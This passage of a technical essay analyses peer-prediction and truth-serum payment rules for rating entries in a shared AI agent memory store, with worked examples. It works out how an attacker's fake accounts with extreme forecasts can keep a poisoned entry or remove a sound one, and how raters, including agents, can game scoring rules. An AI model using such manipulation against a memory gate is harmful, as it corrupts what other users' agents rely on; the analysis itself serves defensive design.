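In the memory example, the rule rejects too many sound entries. With honest raters, it rejects any entry that fails more often than the store's average of 6.25 percent. If ten people rate an entry, a single "unhelpful" is enough to reject it. The rule would then catch 97 percent of the bad entries but also reject 40 percent of the sound ones. With 100 raters it would still reject 23 percent of the sound entries, and with 1,000 about 4 percent. Prelec and colleagues found good results for small groups in simulations, but they drew the priors and vote shares at random. When bad entries are rare, the average failure rate is very close to a sound entry's, so a few "unhelpful" ratings by chance can push a sound entry above the average.

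An operator who knew the two failure rates could reject entries with more than 15 percent "unhelpful" ratings. With 100 honest raters, this rule would misjudge fewer than one in a thousand entries of either kind. An operator who doesn't know the rates can use the raters' forecasts instead, but they are a poor substitute here.

### Twenty-three fake accounts

Suppose 100 honest users rate the bad entry and 30 of them say "unhelpful". An attacker who wants to keep the entry adds fake accounts that say "helpful" but forecast 99 percent "unhelpful" ratings. If f is the fake accounts' share of all raters, the verdict flips when

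0.30(1 − f) < 0.0745(1 − f) + 0.99f

which gives f > 0.186, or about 19 percent. Twenty-three fake accounts are enough. They reduce the actual share of "unhelpful" ratings to 24.4 percent and raise the average forecast to 24.6 percent, so "helpful" becomes the surprisingly popular answer.

Most of the attacker's power comes from the forecasts. If the fake accounts had to forecast 5.9 percent, as satisfied users do, they would need to make up 79 percent of all raters for the attack to work.

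Removing a sound entry is much easier. If five of 100 honest raters say "unhelpful", an attacker can remove the entry with two fake accounts that say "unhelpful" and predict that 1 percent of raters will say the same. Under a majority vote, the attacker would need 91 fake accounts.

Prelec and colleagues warn that a rater could help an option win by forecasting too few votes for it, and they suggest using truth serum payments to discourage this. A user who forecast 99 percent for the bad entry would score −2.6 on the forecast, while an honest disappointed user would score −0.13. The lower score might deter a strategic rater with little to gain from the verdict, but an adversarial rater would accept it.

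### When forecasts can beat a majority vote

Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, studies unpaid raters who want the decision to match their own opinion. Riley looks for rules that treat both answers alike and all raters alike, and that make honesty a rater's best choice under any beliefs consistent with their forecast of the other ratings. Riley proves that any such rule without randomness must choose the majority answer whenever all forecasts are strictly between 0 and 100 percent. Rules that choose partly at random can make some use of forecasts, but the most accurate rules found in a numerical search did not use them.

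Riley shows how the advantage disappears in an example with three debate judges. Each judge favours the first team 40 percent of the time when it is better, and the second team 90 percent of the time when it is better. If the judges are honest, a majority vote picks the better team with probability 0.66, and comparing votes with forecasts raises this to 0.75. But judges who want the team they favour to win will forecast no support for it. If a share s of the judges favours the first team, the average forecast for that team becomes 1 − s. The first team then wins only if s is greater than 1 − s, which is the same as a majority vote.

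In a shared memory, some users probably have no stake in the verdict and will answer honestly. For such mixed groups, Riley proposes the median prediction rule. If u is the share of "unhelpful" ratings and m the median forecast of that share, the gate rejects the entry when

u + λ(½ − m) > ½

where λ sets how much the forecasts count. In Riley's simulations, this made 25 to 50 percent fewer mistakes than a majority vote when half the raters were honest and half strategic. When all raters were strategic, it gave the same result as a majority vote.

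A λ of about 0.8 worked well in the simulations with honest raters. In the memory example, the median forecast is 5.9 percent, so the gate would reject entries with more than about 15 percent "unhelpful" ratings. An operator who knew the failure rates would choose almost exactly the same cutoff, though the match is partly luck.

The table compares the three rules in this example. The first two columns of results are for ten honest raters per entry, and the last two are for a large group in which the fake accounts give the most damaging forecasts described above.

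| Rule | Sound entries rejected | Bad entries kept | Fake share needed to keep a bad entry | Fake share needed to remove a sound one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | almost none | 95% | none | 47% |
| Surprisingly popular | 40% | 3% | 19% | 1.2% |
| Median prediction, λ = 0.8 | 9% | 15% | 37% | 10% |

The median prediction rule looks like the best of the three for a memory gate. It is harder to manipulate because a few extreme forecasts hardly move a median. However, the strategic raters in Riley's simulations push in both directions, so their effects partly cancel out, while an attacker's accounts all push in the same direction.

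Using the truth serum's own scores to decide would be worse. Riley points out that if the gate chose the answer whose supporters scored highest on average, a single rater could veto either answer, because the scores have no lower limit. An attacker could keep a bad entry by voting "unhelpful" while forecasting that nobody would. The attacker's score would then include the logarithm of zero, making the average score of the "unhelpful" raters minus infinity.

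### Smaller groups

Prelec's payments reliably reward honesty only in large groups, and the size needed depends on the prior, which the operator does not know. In a three-rater example from Witkowski and Parkes, 70 percent of items are good. Good items satisfy 80 percent of users, and bad ones satisfy 10 percent. A satisfied rater expects a score of −0.45 for an honest rating and 0.30 for a false one.

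The robust truth serum works with three or more raters and two possible answers. To score your rating, the system takes a second rater's forecast and moves it up or down, depending on what you reported, by the distance from the forecast to 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer. It then uses the quadratic rule to score the adjusted forecast as a prediction of a third rater's report. Your own forecast earns a separate quadratic score.

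Suppose a disappointed user is matched with a satisfied one who forecasts 5.9 percent "unhelpful" ratings. If the disappointed user reports "unhelpful", the method doubles the forecast to 11.9 percent, and if they report "helpful", it lowers the forecast to zero. Someone who knew about both experiences would expect 9.7 percent. This is closer to 11.9 than to zero, so the honest report earns more. Witkowski and Parkes prove this for every combination of experiences. Total scores stay between 0 and 2, even when someone forecasts 0 or 100 percent.

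When failures are rare, however, the reward for honesty is almost zero. In Witkowski and Parkes's example, a satisfied rater gains 0.13 points by telling the truth. In the memory example, a disappointed user gains 0.013 points and a satisfied one less than 0.001. To make honesty worth $1 to the satisfied user, the operator would have to multiply all the scores by more than 1,000.

Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, also drop the assumption that raters share a prior. Each user gives a forecast before using the item and either a second forecast or a rating afterwards. In the version with two forecasts, the system infers the user's experience from whether the forecast rose or fell. This suits hotels, where a website can ask at booking and again after the stay. With an agent's memory, the system would have to interrupt the task to show the user the retrieved entry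 and ask for a forecast.

### More than two answers

An operator who wants to offer a third answer, such as "harmful", could use the mechanism in Radanovic and Faltings (2013), *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. It pays a rater for matching a peer's rating. The payment is 1 divided by the frequency the peer forecast for that rating, so a match pays more when the peer expected the rating to be rare. Each rater's own forecast again earns a separate score.

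In the memory example, a match on "unhelpful" earns 1 / 0.11 = 9.1 points and a match on "helpful" earns 1 / 0.941 = 1.06. An honest rating earns exactly 1 point on average, whether the user is disappointed or satisfied. A disappointed user who says "helpful" averages 0.95 points, and a satisfied user who says "unhelpful" averages 0.54.

Honesty is an equilibrium if raters hold what Radanovic and Faltings call self-predicting beliefs. This means that raters who experienced an outcome assign a higher probability to a peer having experienced it than raters who experienced any other outcome do. With two possible answers, this is true whenever users' experiences are positively correlated, but with three it can fail. For example, users harmed by an entry might blame their own unusual setup, and so think harm to a peer less likely than users who found the entry useless do.

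Radanovic and Faltings also prove that no payment rule based only on ratings can make honesty an equilibrium for every possible set of beliefs, even if those beliefs are self-predicting.

Later designs use the forecasts to check the ratings. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes one that penalises a rater for giving the same rating as a peer but a very different forecast. Two users who share a prior and had the same experience should make the same forecast.

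### A public number in place of forecasts

The peer truth serum doesn't ask raters for forecasts. In *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017), the operator publishes the distribution of past reports. When two raters give the same answer, the operator pays a constant C divided by that answer's published share. If the operator publishes that 6.25 percent of ratings across the store are "unhelpful" and the rest are "helpful", and sets C at $1, a match on "unhelpful" pays $16 and a match on "helpful" pays $1.07.

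A disappointed user then expects $1.76 for telling the truth, and a satisfied user expects just over $1.00. Either would expect $0.95 for lying. Lazy raters expect exactly $1.00 whichever button they press, so the operator can subtract $1 from every payment and leave them with nothing on average. Users who check the entry and report honestly would then average 5 cents. If checking takes 25 cents' worth of a user's time, C has to be about $5 to cover it, and a match on "unhelpful" then pays nearly $80 before the subtraction.

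These payments reward honesty only if the published share lies between the two forecasts that honest users would make, 5.9 and 11 percent. If it fell to 5 percent while users still believed the true share was 6.25 percent, satisfied users would earn more by saying "unhelpful". Faltings and colleagues call such false reports "helpful" because they push the published share back towards the true one. That is fine for an operator who only wants the store's overall failure rate, but a memory gate has to judge individual entries, and the false reports would count against whichever entries those users rated.

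*Extensions of Peer Prediction Incentive Mechanisms* (Richardson, 2024) adapts the peer truth serum to answers on a continuous scale, so raters could report how many minutes an entry saved. Dividing such a scale into a few broad ranges weakens the incentives, while dividing it into many narrow ranges makes payments volatile.

### Asking for more than a click

Users who now press one button would also have to estimate a percentage, or one for each answer if there are three or more. Many would probably skip the question, and others would answer it without thinking. Prelec and colleagues expect people who find forecasting too hard to guess at random or say 50 percent, which moves the verdict towards the majority answer.

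Something like this may have happened when workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, answered general-knowledge questions. The average forecast was between 40 and 60 percent for 81 percent of these questions, compared with 22 percent in the other studies. The surprisingly popular rule reduced errors by only 14 percent on these questions, compared with 48 percent on state capitals. In the memory example, the bad entry would pass if more than 53 percent of its raters forecast 50 percent, even if every rating was honest.

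Even careful users may not know how often memory entries fail. Someone who has rated three entries has little basis for deciding whether the failure rate is 6 or 30 percent. The operator could tell users the store's average failure rate, but an operator who knows that rate can use it directly, as the peer truth serum does.

The system could reduce the burden on users by asking only a few of them for forecasts. In both the robust truth serum and Radanovic and Faltings's version, the reward for a rating depends on someone else's forecast, not the rater's own. Most users could therefore keep pressing one button, with, say, one in ten also asked for a percentage. The system should choose these users at random, because an attacker's accounts would be the first to volunteer.

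Forecasts would be much less of a burden in stores such as SAP's and Spark, where agents do some or all of the rating. An agent can add a percentage to its rating with almost no extra work, but the percentage is useful only if it reflects what happened when the agent used the entry.

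## Scoring each rater across many entries

Ratings of a single entry cannot distinguish two raters who both found it helpful from two who press "helpful" for everything. Ratings of several entries can, because raters who check each entry agree more often when they rate the same entry than when they rate two unrelated ones, while raters who always press the same button agree equally often in both cases.

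*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) bases a payment rule on this difference. Suppose Ann and Ben have both rated entry 1, Ann has also rated entry 2, and Ben has also rated entry 3. Ann gains $1 if her rating of entry 1 matches Ben's, and loses $1 if her rating of entry 2 matches Ben's rating of entry 3. Neither knows in advance which entry will be used for which comparison.

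In the running example, where 80 percent of entries are sound, two honest raters both find an entry helpful with probability 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.6525 and both find it unhelpful with probability 0.1525, so they agree on the same entry 80.5 percent of the time. On two different entries, they agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of the time. Ann therefore earns 18 cents on average by being honest. If she always says "helpful" or flips a coin, she matches Ben equally often on the same entry and on different ones, so she earns nothing on average. Under the payments of $2.62 and $1.54, a rater who never looked at the entries still earned $1.16.

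### A switch point that follows the store

For each rating, Ann gains a point if it matches Ben's rating of the same entry and loses a point if it matches his rating of a different one. Let q be the probability, in her view, that Ben calls this entry helpful, and p the probability that he calls a randomly chosen entry helpful. Saying "helpful" then earns her q − p on average, and saying "unhelpful" earns her p − q. She should say "helpful" only when q is greater than p.

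So the switch point is the share of "helpful" ratings in the whole store. A good experience with an entry raises Ann's expectation above that share, and a bad one lowers it below, so she expects to earn more by being honest in both cases. The operator does not have to know the prior or recalculate anything when the store improves. When 95 percent of entries are sound, a disappointed user expects to gain 19 cents by reporting the failure and lose 19 cents by hiding it, whereas output agreement rewarded users for hiding failures.

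The rule still pays less as bad entries become rarer, because honest raters then agree about most entries anyway. The last two columns assume that checking an entry costs a user 25 cents' worth of effort and that the operator scales the payments to cover it.

| Share of sound entries | Agreement on the same entry | Agreement on different entries | Honest rater's average per $1 at stake | Stake needed to cover 25 cents of effort | Average cost if nobody ever pays a fine |
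| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80.5% | 62.5% | 18 cents | $1.39 | $1.64 |
| 95% | 81.6% | 76.3% | 5.3 cents | $4.68 | $4.93 |
| 98.5% | 81.9% | 80.2% | 1.7 cents | $15.04 | $15.29 |

Few users would accept a rule that can charge them $15 for one rating. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a constant so that no payment is negative, but this constant makes up most of the total paid to users. Combining each user's gains and losses over many ratings into one payment would need a smaller constant.

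Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, provided raters treat their entries alike, no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone checks and reports honestly, although raters would earn the same if they all inverted their ratings. Lazy peers reduce the reward for honesty, but honest raters still earn more than lazy ones. If half of Ann's possible peers are lazy, she averages 9 cents instead of 18, and a lazy rater still averages nothing.

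They also show that a small number of trusted raters is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which nobody checks, even if the system cannot identify them. But the payments would have to be large. If 5 percent of peers are trustworthy and the rest are lazy, checking earns less than a cent per dollar at stake, so the stake must be about $28 to cover 25 cents of effort.

### More than two answers

Suppose the operator adds a third button, "harmful". Users find a sound entry helpful 90 percent of the time, useless 8 percent and harmful 2 percent. For a bad entry the figures are 15, 45 and 40 percent. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse such cases with what they call the Delta matrix. For each pair of answers, it gives the probability of that pair on the same entry minus its probability on two different entries. Here it is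 in percentage points:

| | Ben: helpful | Ben: useless | Ben: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann: helpful | 9.00 | −4.44 | −4.56 |
| Ann: useless | −4.44 | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| Ann: harmful | −4.56 | 2.25 | 2.31 |

If the rule still gives credit only for exact matches, Ann does slightly better by calling a useless entry harmful (2.25 versus 2.19). An entry she finds useless is more likely to be bad, and so more likely to have harmed Ben. Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact matching works when having one experience makes a peer less likely to have had any different one. Peer grades from a large online course platform did not meet this condition.

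Their own rule, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts any pair with a positive entry in the matrix as a match. "Useless" and "harmful" now match, so Ann gains nothing by swapping them. The operator needs to know only which matrix entries are positive, not how large they are. It can also estimate the signs from the ratings. The guarantee then holds approximately, and the approximation improves as more memory entries are rated.

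Correlated agreement is informed truthful, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty by everyone, and strategies that ignore what the rater observed pay strictly less. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. For instance, a user who calls every harmful entry "useless" earns as much as an honest one. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that every misreport lowers the rater's payment if no two rows, and no two columns, of the matrix have the same pattern of signs. The example doesn't meet this condition because its last two rows have the same pattern.

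This problem will be common in memory ratings. If every entry is either sound or bad, each answer is evidence for one or the other, so at least two of any three answers must point the same way. The system then could not reward users for distinguishing a useless entry from a dangerous one, the distinction that matters most to an operator worried about poisoning. It might be able to do so if poisoned entries formed a third group large enough to show up in the ratings as a separate pattern.

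### Paying for information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes a more general principle, which is to reward raters for how much their reports reveal about a peer's reports. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. In the running example, with two answers, Ann's honest rating carries 0.152 bits of information about Ben's. If she hides half of her bad experiences, this falls to 0.062 bits.

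Distorting Ann's report can never increase the information it gives about Ben's. Let X be Ann's experience, R her report and Y Ben's report, and write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y. The argument has four steps.

1. Ann produces R from X, perhaps with the help of a coin. Once we know X, learning R tells us nothing more about Y.
2. So X and R together carry exactly as much information about Y as X does alone, which is I(X; Y).
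3. We can also count the same total in the other order, as the information in R plus whatever X adds once we know R. This gives I(X; Y) = I(R; Y) + I(X; Y given R).
4. The last term cannot be negative, so I(R; Y) is at most I(X; Y).

This result, the data-processing inequality, holds for any strategy Ben uses, as long as he uses the same one for every entry. Honesty is therefore a best reply even to lazy or dishonest peers, although every report earns zero against a lazy peer.

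Mutual information depends on the probabilities behind the ratings, but the operator sees only a handful of ratings. For the standard measure of mutual information, no payment based on a fixed number of ratings can be unbiased, meaning right on average. Kong later found a measure that does allow an unbiased payment. It is the square of a determinant, (ad − bc)², where a is the probability that both raters say "helpful", d is the probability that both say "unhelpful", and b and c are the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement.

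The determinant is zero when the two reports are independent. For honest raters in the running example, it is 0.6525 × 0.1525 − 0.0975² = 0.09. If Ann reports a good experience correctly with probability x and a bad one with probability y, her strategy multiplies the determinant by x + y − 1. This factor lies between −1 and 1, so no strategy can increase the square of the determinant.

### How many ratings this takes

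Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) work out in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* how many entries two raters must share before any payment of this kind is possible. With three or fewer shared entries, the only payment that works is zero. With four or five shared entries and two possible answers, the squared determinant is the only measure that works, and with six, other measures also work.

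In their version of the payment for four shared entries, a rater gets 8/3 if the two raters agree on all four, rating two "helpful" and two "unhelpful", or if they disagree on all four and each gives two of each answer. If each of the four possible combinations of their answers occurs exactly once, the rater loses 4/3. Every other outcome pays zero.

In the running example, honest raters earn an average reward of 0.13 per batch of four entries, and only about one batch in twelve earns or loses them anything. If checking four entries takes $1 of effort, the winning payment has to be about $21. When 95 percent of entries are sound, the average reward falls to 0.011 and the winning payment rises to about $233. The reward shrinks much faster than Dasgupta and Ghosh's because the determinant is squared.

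Their rule also needs less data, since Ann and Ben need to share only one entry. It needs less because it relies on users' experiences with the same entry being positively correlated, which the determinant does not require. With two buttons and a shared memory, this assumption will usually be reasonable, and I think it is worth making.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves that n possible answers require at least 2n shared entries, so three buttons require six entries. It also proves that when one rater has more possible answers than the other, no rule of this kind with a fixed number of entries can reward both raters. A store that let agents grade entries on a five-point scale but gave people two buttons would have this problem.

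If two users each rated 50 of the 1,144 entries in SAP's store at random, they would have about two in common. They would have to rate about 68 each to expect four. The overlap should be higher among people who work on similar tasks, and agents can rate far more entries than people can. The system could also increase the overlap by choosing whom to ask for a rating.

Aznag and colleagues describe a payment rule that needs only three shared entries on average, because it usually stops early. When it continues, the payment grows the longer a rater goes without repeating their original answer. They point out that a rater who notices this can raise the payment at will by continuing to give the other answer.

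*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) offers an alternative for stores where each user rates very little. Three raters judge each entry, and a rater may judge only one or two entries in total. The system uses all the ratings together to estimate how often raters make mistakes. It then scores each rater against a random peer's answer, treating that answer as the truth but correcting for the estimated error rates. The method needs many raters and one bit of outside knowledge about the overall mix of entries, such as whether most of them are sound, which a memory operator should be able to supply easily.

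### Entries that are not alike

All these rules assume that entries look alike to a rater before the rater has used them, but a real store mixes well-tested commands with untested guesses. Suppose 98.5 percent of entries in one category are sound, while 75 percent of ratings across the whole store are "helpful". A user disappointed by an entry from that category still expects a peer to rate it "helpful" with probability 0.81, which is above 0.75, so the user earns more by also rating it "helpful". The operator can prevent this by taking entries 2 and 3 from the same category as entry 1, but then users need to have rated enough entries in each category.

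Dasgupta and Ghosh also point out that if raters can see which entries will be hard to check, they have a reason to make an effort only on the easy ones. Agent memory adds another problem, because one faulty entry can lead an agent to write several more like it. If Ann rates one of these copies and Ben rates another, and both give low ratings, their agreement lowers their scores. The comparison entries should therefore come from unrelated sessions.

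The rules also assume that a rater treats every entry the same way. Someone who rates ten entries at the end of a session may not, for example because they feel they have already complained enough. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that under the determinant payment, honesty remains a best reply even among strategies that depend on all the experiences together, as long as the peers treat every entry alike.

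It does do harm if both raters use it. In Frongillo's example, half of all experiences are good and the two raters always have the same experience. If both answer honestly, each earns 1/4 on average. If both ignore their experiences and answer "helpful, unhelpful, helpful, unhelpful", each earns 1 every time. Showing each user the entries in a different random order would break this pattern, but users could still coordinate on something visible in the entries.

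### Raters who are not alike

Suppose half the entries in a store follow the front-end team's conventions and half follow the back-end team's. Users find their own team's entries helpful 90 percent of the time and the other team's 15 percent. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest users would earn an average of 28 cents per dollar at stake when paired with a teammate and lose an average of 28 cents when paired with someone from the other team. If the teams were equally large and the system paired users at random, honest users would earn nothing on average.

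*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) sorts raters into a few groups by how they rate, then learns how each group's ratings relate to every other group's. This avoids learning a separate relationship for every pair of users, since 1,000 users form almost 500,000 pairs. With groups, the number of ratings needed grows in proportion to the number of raters. On eight sets of real crowdsourced labels, a few groups were enough to keep the error from grouping small.

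Their mechanism can reward a useful rater who uses the scale oddly. If one group of students gives only As and Es, the mechanism might learn to count their A as agreeing with a careful grader's B. It can even reward a group that reverses good and bad grades, since reversed grades carry the same information. A memory gate would also have to account for the reversal, or it would keep the entries that such a group knows to be bad.

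The grouping makes incentives approximate, and the system can calculate payments only after it has collected enough ratings, which in the course example means at the end of the semester. Some learning is unavoidable. Agarwal and colleagues cite an impossibility result showing that no rule based on ratings alone can strictly reward honesty among raters who differ unless the operator knows how their experiences are distributed.

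They expect Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to work with two buttons despite most differences between users, without grouping them. Experts and beginners may find entries helpful at different rates, but both are more likely to succeed with a sound entry. The rule fails in the two-team example because what helps one team hinders the other. Such cases should be rarer in a store that, like Hu and colleagues' design, keeps personal and team preferences out of its shared entries.

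### Badges and thresholds

Everything so far assumes that raters care about their average payment. Many systems would instead offer a badge, or reviewing privileges like those Wilson proposes for cq, to anyone whose score stays above some level. Rewarding raters this way can change their best strategy.

Suppose Ann and Ben both rate the same two entries, and the system uses each entry once for the reward and once for the deduction. In the running example, an honest Ann scores 1 with probability 0.199, −1 with probability 0.019, and 0 otherwise. If she always says "helpful", she always scores 0. So if she would lose a badge for a negative score, always saying "helpful" is safer, even though rating honestly gives her a higher average score.

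Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, which they call stochastically dominant truthfulness. For every possible score, an honest rater must be at least as likely as any other rater to reach or exceed it. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones. Output agreement meets this standard when its strong assumption about signals holds, but correlated agreement and the peer truth serum do not.

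Any truthful rule with bounded scores will meet this requirement if the operator pays in lottery tickets, as Miller and colleagues suggested. But a single win or loss is weak evidence of how carefully someone rated. Holding a separate lottery for each small group of entries and averaging the results preserves more information. Even so, correlated agreement loses a lot of information, because only a quarter of the questions still help to distinguish effort from laziness, by Zhang and colleagues' count.

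Their new rule, enforced agreement, avoids lotteries. The operator decides in advance how many of a user's ratings will count as "helpful", say 75 out of 100. If the user gives more than that, the system changes randomly chosen ones to "unhelpful". If the user gives fewer, it changes some "unhelpful" ratings to "helpful". It then rewards the user simply for agreeing with a peer.

In the running example, a user who always presses "helpful" has 25 ratings flipped and agrees with an honest peer on 62.5 entries on average, compared with about 79 for an honest user. If the badge requires agreement on 70 entries, an honest user gets it about 99 percent of the time and a user who always presses "helpful" gets it about 5 percent of the time. The flips are needed only for scoring, so the gate can use the original ratings.

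Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule has the stronger guarantee whatever target the operator picks, provided there are only two possible answers and experiences are positively correlated. With more than two answers, the guarantee fails. They also compared payment rules in simulations based on real yes-or-no labels, with 50 raters who each judged 50 of 500 items. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed the smallest budget to get a given level of effort.

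### Rankings instead of ratings

When experiences come in degrees, ratings under output agreement can drift towards one answer, and Frongillo notes that the determinant payment also generally stops giving users an incentive to be truthful. If the system asks users for a ranking instead, they don't need a cutoff for what counts as "helpful". An agent that retrieves five entries for a task could ask the user, or itself, which helped most.

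*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying raters according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order as a peer. Rewarding simple agreement works for orderings even though it fails for ratings. Suppose 95 percent of entries are sound, and a user found entry A helpful and entry B unhelpful. A peer will probably find both helpful. But among peers who prefer one of them, about four will prefer A for every one who prefers B, so the user does best by reporting the true order.

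The proof covers several standard models of noisy ranking and allows some raters to be more accurate than others. It gives the same stronger guarantee that Zhang and colleagues wanted for badges and extends to lists of the best few items. But it assumes that the items look alike beforehand and that raters lean towards the same underlying order. The front-end and back-end teams would not lean towards the same order.

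A memory gate can use rankings to choose which entries to show first. Rankings are less useful for deletion, because a user who ranks five bad entries still puts one of them at the top.

### One rater and a private memory

A private memory has only one user, so there is no second rater like Ben. But if the rater is an agent, the operator can run it more than once. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows how to score a worker by comparing its repeated runs.

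The agent rates an entry, and a fresh copy of the agent rates the same entry again. If the two ratings differ, the score is −1. If they match, the system has the agent rate randomly chosen entries until one gets that same rating, and the score is the number of entries this took, minus one. A match on a rare rating therefore scores more. An agent that always says "helpful" gets a match on the first random entry and scores 0. In the running example, an honest agent averages 0.48, and the procedure takes about 3.5 runs on average, with no upper limit.

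Robertson proves that the agent cannot raise its average score by distorting what it observed. The runs must be independent, so each copy must start without access to earlier runs or ratings. A person would remember their earlier ratings, so the method only works for ratings by agents. Repeating a whole task several times to rate one entry could also take more computation than the entry is worth.

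A more serious weakness is that the score measures whether ratings consistently distinguish one entry from another, which they can do for irrelevant reasons. An agent that calls an entry helpful whenever it has an even number of words would always agree with itself. If half the entries have an even number of words, this agent averages 1, twice the honest agent's average. Robertson's proof does not rule this out, because it compares honest reports only with distorted versions of them. The method could help an operator find agents that rate carelessly, but the operator would still need other evidence that the agents are judging whether the entry helped.

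## Equilibria in which the ratings carry no information

The payment rules described so far reward honesty when the other raters are honest. If the others do something else, the same rules can reward a rater for doing the same. Suppose raters earn $1.54 for matching on "helpful" and $2.62 for matching on "unhelpful". If everyone presses "helpful" without looking, each rater earns $1.54 every time, and anyone who presses "unhelpful" earns nothing. If everyone presses "unhelpful", each rater earns $2.62. Honest raters average only $1.41 because they sometimes disagree, and they have to check the entries.

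Both kinds of blind agreement are equilibria, and raters have a stronger incentive to stick to them than to honesty. A rater who deviates from blind agreement loses $1.54 or $2.62, while a rater who lies when the others are honest loses $1.

Jurca and Faltings show that whenever a rule compares a report with just one other, at least one kind of blind agreement pays more than honesty. In the running example, two honest raters both say "helpful" 65.25 percent of the time and both say "unhelpful" 15.25 percent of the time, so each earns

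0.6525 × 1.54 + 0.1525 × 2.62 = 1.41

The two percentages add up to less than 100, so this average must be lower than the larger payment. The gap widens as the share of sound entries in the store rises. When 80 percent of entries are sound, users who all press "unhelpful" earn 1.9 times as much as they would by rating honestly. At 95 percent they earn 3.8 times as much, and at 98.5 percent they earn 6.5 times as much.

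If everyone says "helpful", the gate keeps every entry, the rule that performed worst in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. If everyone says "unhelpful", it deletes the whole store.

### Why no rule can remove these equilibria

Suppose the other raters all ignore what they saw. Nothing about an entry then helps you predict their reports, so checking it cannot raise your payment. You can only choose the button, or mix of buttons, that pays best given their reports. They face the same choice, and John Nash proved that any game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium. So any rule that only compares ratings with one another has an equilibrium in which the ratings carry no information about the entries. Gao and colleagues write that "agents can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy".

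Designers can still make raters earn less in these equilibria than they would by rating honestly, or make the equilibria harder to coordinate on. Jurca and Faltings do this by comparing each rating with at least three others. They reason that even a good product sometimes fails, so a rule should not pay the most for unanimity. With four raters, their rule pays a rater when exactly two of the other three gave the same rating. It also pays a small amount to anyone who disagrees with a unanimous group, so if the other three all press "helpful", a rater earns more by pressing "unhelpful".

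In the running example, the payments are about $6.29 for "helpful" and $12.37 for "unhelpful", and honest raters earn $1.82 on average. With these payments, honesty is the only equilibrium in which all four raters follow the same strategy without randomising. But it is also an equilibrium for three raters to always press "unhelpful" and the fourth to always press "helpful", because nobody gains by switching. The three earn $12.37 each and the fourth earns the token amount. To reach this equilibrium, the raters would have to agree on which of them presses "helpful", which is harder than agreeing that they will all press the same button.

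Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, leave the other equilibria in place but make them pay less. They prove that with two possible answers, an operator who knows the prior can generally set payments so that raters earn strictly more in the honest equilibrium than in any other, including those in which raters randomise. The result requires that one answer be more common than the other and that users' experiences be positively correlated.

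Their rule uses the reports of all the other raters, and a simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose 21 people rate each entry, and each gets an extra $2 unless the other 20 all give the same rating. No rater can influence their own bonus, so the incentive to be honest stays the same. Honest raters now average $3.20, and raters who all press "unhelpful" still earn $2.62. In another equilibrium, which pays $2.97, everyone presses "helpful" at random 63 percent of the time.

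With only 11 raters per entry, no bonus of this kind works. Ten honest raters all agree about a third of the time, so honest raters often miss the bonus. The bonus would have to exceed $1.79 for honest rating to pay more than everyone pressing "unhelpful", but above $1.41 pressing at random pays more than honest rating. Few entries in a store like SAP's are likely to get 21 ratings.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule requires neither the prior nor a large number of raters. It pays 18 cents per dollar at stake for honest ratings and nothing when everyone gives the same rating regardless of what they observed.

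### When everyone swaps the labels

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters earn the same 18 cents if they all call helpful entries "unhelpful" and unhelpful entries "helpful". *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) shows that no payment rule that works without the prior can exclude this.

Two stores can produce the same pattern of reports even though users are honest in only one of them. In the first, 75 percent of experiences are good and everyone swaps the labels. In the second, 75 percent are bad and everyone is honest. The operator receives the same reports from both, so it pays the same. It also pays the same for honesty in the first store as for swapping in the second. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in the first store, swapping would have to pay strictly more than honesty in the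 second, so no payment rule can favour honesty in both without information about which store it is applied to.

Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a rule that comes as close as this result allows. Their Disagreement Mechanism needs at least six raters, who each give a rating and a forecast of the other ratings. It builds on the rule described earlier that penalises two raters who give the same rating but different forecasts. On its own, that rule rewards raters most when they all give the same answer and forecast that everyone else will.

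To remove this attraction, Kong and Schoenebeck split the raters into two groups and subtract one group's average score from each score in the other. They then add a score that depends on two other raters. It rises when those two give different ratings and different forecasts, and falls when they give the same rating but different forecasts. In the running example, honest raters average 0.053 points, while raters who all give the same answer and forecast average zero. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that raters score strictly higher in the honest equilibrium than in any other equilibrium where all raters use the same strategy, except those that only swap the labels.

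They call label swaps unnatural and risky, because raters would have to coordinate closely and still do all the work of checking. With two buttons, an operator who knows one fact, such as that most entries are sound, can also detect a swap. An operator who knows the prior can set payments that make swapping unprofitable. Under the payments of $1.54 and $2.62, a disappointed user whose peers all swap expects $0.94 for joining them and $1.02 for saying "unhelpful", so swapping is not an equilibrium.

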